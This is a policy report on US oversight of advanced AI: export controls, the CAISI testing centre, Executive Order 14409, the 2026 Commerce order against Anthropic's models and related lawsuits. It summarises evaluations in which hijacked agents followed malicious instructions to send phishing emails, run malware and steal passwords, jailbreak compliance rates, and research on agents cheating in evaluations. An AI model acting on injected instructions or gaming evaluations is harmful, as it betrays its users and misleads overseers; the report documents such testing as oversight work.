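Public comments can keep a control narrow, because companies and scientists can point out what else it would restrict, but they also take time. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised the Commerce Department for not acting after two rounds of comments, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*.

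However, the department can avoid the wait. Section 4817 lets it impose interim controls, including through is-informed letters. It can also use its general powers under ECRA, as it did for the October 2022 chip rules.

### Votes on licences

Commerce shares most licence applications with the Defense, State and Energy departments. Under a 1995 executive order whose procedures Congress endorsed in ECRA, those three departments have 30 days to recommend a decision. If the departments disagree, a committee discusses the case and its chair, a Commerce official, decides it without needing a majority. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to the department heads and then to the President.

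This gives Commerce an advantage, since another department has to keep appealing to overturn its decision. Reports that Kessler approved some H200 sales over other agencies' objections are consistent with that. The departments also vote on the Entity List, where adding a company is easier than removing one because it takes a majority rather than a unanimous vote.

### What a company can still take to court

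A company that objects to a federal agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to seek comments on most new rules and lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. ECRA exempts export controls from nearly all of that law (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). The main exceptions concern penalties, so a company accused of breaking the rules can still get a hearing. A company that thinks a licence refusal was unreasonable has no right to one, although Commerce must tell it why the licence was refused.

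Because the Commerce Department's TikTok ban relied on IEEPA, a judge in 2020 could fault the department for failing to consider alternatives. Under the exemption, the same complaint about an ECRA control would normally fail.

Companies can still bring constitutional claims, such as a free speech claim like Bernstein's or a due process claim like Ralls's. They can also argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but they have to show a clear violation of the statute, not just a doubtful interpretation. FedEx made this argument after Commerce claimed the power to penalise it for carrying illegal exports even if it did not know what was in the packages. It lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2022.

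Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, seemed to have a better argument against its 2020 listing, which Commerce had based on alleged forced labour. The ECRA clause that creates the Entity List refers to threats such as weapons programmes, terrorism and attacks on infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different part of the act, so the company argued that Commerce could not list it over labour abuses. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing, noting that another clause lets officials take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. A clause that broad makes it hard to prove that officials have clearly exceeded their powers, which is also a difficulty in the 2026 lawsuit over Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

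### Are the limits too strong or too weak?

Supporters of tougher export controls argue that these limits make the controls late and easy to avoid. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, which is a fair worry about most regulators. But BIS can already issue a rule that takes effect at once or send a company a letter, so when it acts late, the cause is more likely to be disagreement over how much trade to give up. Public comments might even prevent some loopholes. If BIS had sought them before it issued the 2022 chip rules, someone could have warned it that Nvidia would design a chip just below the threshold.

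The argument is more convincing for published information, since developers can avoid a licence requirement by posting dangerous code or model weights online. But requiring a licence before publication would recreate the problem in Bernstein's case unless officials had to follow clear criteria and meet short deadlines, and a court could review their decisions.

The record gives more support to critics who think the limits are too weak. Officials suspended the foreign-availability test for encryption and can postpone public comment on a new technology. Even a clear prohibition may have no effect if nobody wants to enforce it. ECRA's ban on licence fees did not stop the revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia and AMD, because the companies best placed to object wanted the licences.

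The encryption controls fell because a large industry united against them. IBM, Microsoft and Citigroup were among those that commented on the 2000 rules. A single company that receives a letter from BIS has no such coalition, and it may need the bureau's approval for its next sale. The Ninth Circuit noted that encryption vendors told the 1996 research panel they avoided criticising the licensing process in public because they were "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators".

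## What has the US government's AI testing body been asked to test?

The Commerce Department set up an AI testing body in 2023 to study the safety of AI models in general. Officials have since dropped some subjects and added others, including competition with China and the political content of Chinese models. In June 2026 President Trump gave the most sensitive task, judging how well the strongest models can hack, to the Treasury and two security agencies. The testing body still exists, but it has less control over what it tests and publishes.

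### The 2023 order and the AI Safety Institute

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Until then, officials had used the power to demand information mostly to survey defence suppliers.

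A company had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. The report had to cover the training, how the company protected the model's weights, and the results of its tests for dangerous abilities.

Biden's order defined models of concern as those that could seriously threaten security, "national economic security" or public health. Congress had left "national economic security" out of the CFIUS statute in 2007. The order's examples were much narrower than its definition: helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

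BIS proposed a rule in 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to The Daily Signal, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. Testing was always voluntary. The institute's early tasks included developing standards for identifying AI-generated content, which has little to do with weapons or hacking.

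In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not include every leading developer. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart nevertheless published findings on one model from each company, covering biology, cyberattacks and software development.

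### The renaming and the AI Action Plan

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", in effect a complaint about scope creep. Part of the centre's new remit was narrower. It would study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

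But the centre's remit also grew. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page under its latest name, lists tasks that mostly date from the renaming. They include assessing how widely people adopt foreign AI systems and "the state of international AI competition", looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and representing American interests against burdensome foreign regulation.

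Some of these tasks are economic, and the last is to advocate for an industry whose products the centre tests. A foreign government that receives one of its findings about an American model has some reason to wonder whether the centre was assessing the model or helping the industry.

The list does not mention loss of human control, one of the three dangers in Biden's order. But the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, and the centre has published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

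In the national security section of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the centre to evaluate models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. In a different section, on free speech and American values, it told the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The White House therefore did not originally present that task as a security test. In the same section, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

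### What the centre found in Chinese models

The centre has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models since then. All five measured capability, but their other contents varied.

| Published | Model | Other subjects | Party narratives tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, adoption | Yes |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Adoption | Yes |
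| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cost | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hijacking, safeguards | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber safeguards | No |

The first of these, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

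The security results were more striking. In a hijacking test, an AI agent encounters malicious instructions while working for a user, for example in an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

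Testing for hijacking clearly belongs in a security evaluation, since a company deciding whether to let a model handle its email needs to know about that risk, but comparing costs does not. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which cost 35% less on average for similar results. Lutnick used the evaluation partly as an advertisement, announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

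The centre's staff do not appear to have chosen results to suit him. Their later reports include several findings that favour Chinese developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those where DeepSeek did well.

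This evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, although the gap appeared to be about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. The centre calculated one overall figure using a method from school examinations, which treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the right and wrong answers. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

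The centre then converts ability into points, with each additional 400 points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This gap implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time.

Measuring the lag is partly a way to track commercial competition, but it also has a security use. If an American model can do something dangerous, the lag gives a rough idea of when anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same. The lag may be shorter for hacking than for general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this freely downloadable model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking.

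GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Such safeguards matter less in a downloadable model, since users who run it themselves can remove them.

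NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most recent and the narrowest of the five evaluations. American and British evaluators told Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result shows that the model can break into small, weakly protected systems, but it is weaker evidence about well-defended ones.

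### Do Party narratives belong in a security test?

In the 2025 evaluations, the centre also asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often their answers contained Chinese Communist Party narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did, but that ratio alone does not show how common such answers were.

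The centre expanded its set of questions before it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, so the model's scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The evaluation calls this censorship, but repeating a claim is different from refusing to discuss a subject.

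There is a case for such a test, because a foreign government that can shape the answers millions of people get from a chatbot can spread propaganda that few of them would notice. The results may also be evidence about the developer, since a company that trains its model to follow the Party's line on Taiwan might obey a secret order to put in a backdoor too. The written remit covers "malign foreign influence", so the centre did not exceed its instructions.

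But this test measures opinions, unlike the hijacking test, which measures whether an agent will give a stranger its user's passwords. Government employees must decide which political claims are misleading in order to run it, and the method isn't limited to Chinese claims. The government already takes an interest in the politics of American models. The month the Action Plan came out, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. An agency with a method for scoring one government's narratives could adapt it to check for other views that officials dislike.

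The Kimi scores are also weak evidence of harm to Americans, because most of them would use the model in English, where it agreed with far fewer of the talking points. Censorship is weak evidence of backdoors, since Chinese law requires developers to censor their models whether or not they would sabotage them, so it would be better to test for backdoors directly.

The narrative test therefore fits the centre's remit but not a narrow idea of security. The Action Plan lists it under free speech, which seems to reflect the same view. The centre left the test out of the three evaluations it published in 2026, but no one has announced a change of policy, and the remit still allows it.

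### How the centre lost ground in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked as a researcher. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

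Even so, the centre's access to models grew. In May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Action Plan. The centre can test some American models with part of their safeguards switched off, which shows what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

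### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order deals with defending computer networks. For example, it requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 3 deals with testing models before release.

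The order's first clause requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to jointly develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI. CAISI's remit gives it the lead only on *unclassified* evaluations, so classifying the benchmark put the main test outside its control.

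The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. This makes technical sense because the NSA knows more about hacking than any other federal agency. But the agency also has its own interests. In the 1990s, it helped decide which encryption products companies could export while it was trying to read foreign messages. It has reportedly been using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Three days after the order, Trump told security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. If the NSA wants early use of a model, it might not be the best judge of how many others should have it.

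The second clause describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days of access.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they can have it before the public does. This stage makes sense because a hospital or power company with early access can fix its weaknesses before criminals get the same tool. But early access to the strongest model is also a commercial advantage, and the order gives no criteria for choosing who receives it. A bank that is left out may be less secure than its competitors and slower to build products with the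 model.

Under the third clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is the most explicit limit in the order, but it only prevents officials from citing section 3 as the authority for a licence. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's export controls, which the department used against two Anthropic models ten days later. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue the government for violating the limit.

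As written, the order covers a narrow list of harms, which includes hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. Developers choose whether to take part. The range of models covered is harder to judge, because the threshold is secret and the NSA can change it without telling the public. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern to scope creep, that dangerous models could escape review if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. It also notes that agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

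### The limits on publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The reported motive was concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI already did.

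The concern would justify withholding some details, such as how a model found an unpatched flaw, because they could help an attacker. An overall score, or a finding that a model is easy to hijack, reveals much less and helps people protect themselves.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made a similar point in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the centre publish its research where possible, arguing that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The order is ambiguous on this point. It clearly lets the director decide which models are covered, but says only that officials will share assessments "as appropriate".

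The centre still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so either the pause did not apply to Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them. American models appear in those two reports only for comparison. If that pattern reflects a policy, the public will learn about the dangers of foreign models but not of the American models it uses most.

Political control over publication also began before the order. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed internal for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do.

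### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework on 1 August 2026, the deadline in Trump's order. They showed it to selected technology companies a few days later but did not publish it.

Three people familiar with the framework told POLITICO that it would apply to the top American models and exempt open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exemption keeps the review small and spares developers who have little money for compliance. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so testing beforehand is more valuable for these models than for closed ones. The exemption makes more sense if open models stay well behind, but they may not, since the centre itself found a four-month gap in hacking.

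By September more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports their argument that secrecy favours the biggest companies, which have seen the rules, over smaller and open-source developers, most of whom have not. Some of those developers may have nothing to comply with if open-weight models are exempt, but they cannot confirm that without the text. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September.

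The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, sued, and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined in a letter to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

Keeping the benchmark's questions secret is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models to score below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the list of harms, the kinds of models covered, or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

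### Who directs the centre

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a news report cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The news report added that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

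In November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics told the AP that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

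The centre was never legally independent, since its staff answered to the President through the head of NIST and the Commerce Secretary. But NIST has a long habit of publishing its methods and defending its measurements, which the President's own staff do not share. The informality of the transfer is also a problem, because a written one would show who can now choose the centre's tests or hold back a result. With an informal transfer, the remit on NIST's website stays the same while somebody else decides how to interpret it.

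### The British institute

Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025, four months before the US renamed its institute, ministers renamed Britain's the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The British and American governments both wanted to stop using the word "safety". British ministers removed political speech from their institute's priorities, while the American government told its centre to examine it in Chinese models. When the two bodies tested Kimi K3 together in 2026, they looked only at hacking.

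The British remit is broader than this suggests. Ministers also gave the institute a new team to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, which are serious but not catastrophic harms. Its researchers have since studied how well chatbots can change people's political views. That work measures a capability of the model and does not score the views themselves, so it is closer to security research than the Party-narrative test is. But it shows how easily a tester can return to a subject that ministers had set aside.

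The British institute has two advantages that do not depend on its remit. It is the UK government's main office for work on frontier AI, whereas the United States divides that responsibility among the Treasury, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House. It also publishes a great deal, so outsiders can compare what it studies with what ministers said it would study. The limits on its remit are only a statement of policy, and a later minister could change them without asking Parliament.

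## What happened when export controls were used on AI models in 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest AI models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. During those weeks OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States had begun to license AI models without passing a law.

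### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic has used the name Mythos for more than one model. The first, announced in April, had hacking skills that alarmed officials and led to Executive Order 14409. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both came out on 9 June. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to a limited group. The export order covered both June releases but not the April model.

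The order, an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It treated a foreign national's use of either model as an export that needed a licence, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as The Next Web (2026) explained, so it turned both models off worldwide that day. Companies with only American staff also lost service if their software relied on Fable 5. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

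On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter about Mythos 5. It exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense because officials could check a short list of infrastructure operators but not the general public.

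### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's first letter gave no details of the danger. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, writes that an American company had told senior officials about a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. The fear was that users could then find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed how much the jailbreak could do. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find similar flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and said it relied on monitoring to catch the attempts that succeeded. It argued that almost no company could release a new frontier model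 if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because the government did not publish its evidence and Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic's best point is its comparison with GPT-5.5, since shutting down one model achieves little if a competing model can do the same thing. But a jailbreak that exposes minor flaws in one demonstration might expose serious ones in another, and officials could reasonably have wanted time to find out.

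The order was still poorly suited to that danger. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, the American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5, while a Canadian engineer working on the model's safeguards would have lost access. The order dealt with the jailbreak only because Anthropic had to go further than the government asked.

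Anthropic had also cooperated with the government before the launch. The company says that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But voluntary testing gave Anthropic nothing like the safe harbour that comes with CFIUS clearance.

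### Was using the models an export?

One of the two legal grounds Commerce cited was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which covers items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that those countries include Russia, China and Venezuela, but that the order applied to foreign nationals of every country. Commerce also did not explain what military intelligence use it had in mind. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills made the risk plausible, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

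A block on Russian and Chinese accounts would not stop spies, as the government could argue, because they hide their nationality. But the same is true of every online service, and acting on that argument would turn a rule about a few countries into one about the whole world.

The other ground, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, fits better because its interim controls on emerging technologies are not tied to particular countries. But several departments are supposed to identify those technologies together, and a judge might have questioned whether they had done so for two models that were three days old.

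Both grounds still require an export, so Commerce had to show that the export rules covered the models and that Anthropic was sending or releasing them to foreigners.

On the first point, ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the design notes for a chipmaking machine. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce did not name any item for which Anthropic's models were necessary. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before AI models like these existed. The AI Diffusion Rule covered only a model's weights, so the June letter appears to be the first time Commerce treated a model itself as controlled technology.

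The second point is harder for the government. Customers send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website in June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not alone count as a release.

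The government's best argument may be distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers do this. If the answers can carry a model's abilities abroad, enough of them begin to look like an export. Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. With enough effort, an engineer can work back from object code to the source code, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Sending object code abroad does count as an export, but a foreign customer of Fable 5 receives no part of the model, and few customers ask enough questions to distil it.

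The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which a single answer could count as technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. An answer that explained how to build a restricted missile part might qualify. This theory avoids the access problem, because the user does receive the answer. But Commerce restricted the models as a whole, and most of what people ask them has nothing to do with controlled items.

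The order's legal basis was strongest for the foreign employees at Anthropic who handle the weights, since showing them the weights probably is a release of technology. But in the second letter, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5.

Congress was considering a bill at the time, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes propose a bill to remove doubt, and judges usually give little weight to bills that have not passed. Better evidence is the government's later rule on overseas data centres, issued in November 2026, which restricted the chips instead of the remote use of them. The government would have had little reason to take this indirect approach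 if remote use were already an export.

The government could have tried the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the Treasury already uses to bar some cloud services to Russia. But the exemption that stopped the first TikTok ban might have applied. Harvard Law Review describes this route as even weaker than the one Commerce chose.

Commerce therefore probably went beyond what the export rules allow when it restricted ordinary customers. Mayer Brown warns that if Commerce was right, any company selling an AI product online, not just Anthropic, could need licences for its foreign customers, and perhaps for foreign employees who maintain its systems.

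### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The litigation technology start-up had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA. It asked the judge to cancel the order, and also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Harvard Law Review writes that the export rules lack the exemption for informational materials, but ECRA has its own, more limited version.

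Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling or settlement in the case is publicly known. The government could argue that there was nothing left to decide, and Legion could answer that Lutnick might send another letter. Like the textile company Changji Esquel, Legion would also have had to show a clear violation of the statute.

The legal question is therefore still open, as it was for encryption after the 2000 rule change. Anthropic may have chosen not to sue because it expected negotiation to work faster, and it did get part of its access back within two weeks. It is less likely that Anthropic feared offending the government, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

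### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned to open them to everyone, but at the government's request it gave them first to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, describes the partners as vetted by the government, but OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had told the government about their participation.

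OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and the best route to a wider launch. It also said it did not think this kind of government access should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

No public order required OpenAI to wait. The voluntary framework that Trump's order called for did not exist until August, so OpenAI was not following the framework's procedures either. The 12-day delay was short and gave some defenders a chance to use the models before criminals could. OpenAI may have agreed with the request on the merits, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models offline, so its agreement is weak evidence that the system was voluntary.

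### The Pentagon and the "supply chain risk"

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in a separate dispute since February over contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused to relax the terms, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon relied on a 2018 law about government purchasing that lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts, and from subcontractors' work on them, to reduce a risk to national security. The agency head must first find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The statute defines the risk as the chance that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, to spy on its users or disrupt its use.

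On 25 September two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion. They noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The company and the Pentagon had also argued about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. The majority thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. They rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's support for AI regulation.

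The military does need to know whether its software will work, and it is free to buy from someone else. But the designation also restricted what other contractors could use in their work for the Pentagon. The statute's main examples are hostile acts, such as sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their reading, even though Congress's own words described different threats. Their interpretation expanded the harms the law covers, which is a form of scope creep. CCIA, an industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk.

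Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon skipped the advance notice the law requires, and that the ruling conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation. In July, the California judge seemed unconvinced that the Pentagon had acted on a credible threat rather than in retaliation for criticism, as Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label* reported.

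The request was still pending on 20 November. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The request about cryptography research

By late 2026 the government was also trying to influence research that companies had not yet turned into products. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China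 would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies did.

The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government, limited who could see them, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. But they did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

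The two accounts are compatible, since the companies could have received a request and not mentioned it. More demands may follow. Two people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research, reportedly including security clearances.

The security case for caution is strong, because a method for breaking common encryption could expose banks, hospitals and governments at once. The NSA has the same conflict of interest as in the 1990s, since it benefits from weaknesses that nobody else knows about. But this time it publicly urged organisations to switch to the newer standards, and did so sooner than the companies expected. It would not have done that if it had mainly wanted to preserve the weaknesses.

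A compulsory version would raise harder legal questions than the Fable 5 order did. If researchers needed official permission to publish mathematics, they could argue that the requirement was a prior restraint on speech, as Bernstein did about the licensing rules for his encryption code.

### Is this a licensing system?

Under de facto licensing, no law requires government approval, but companies do not release a product without it. The Center for American Progress, a left-of-centre think tank, says the administration now has such a system because it decides which standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. The think tank worries most about secret favouritism, and gives the hypothetical example of a White House that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but keeps it from the Democrats.

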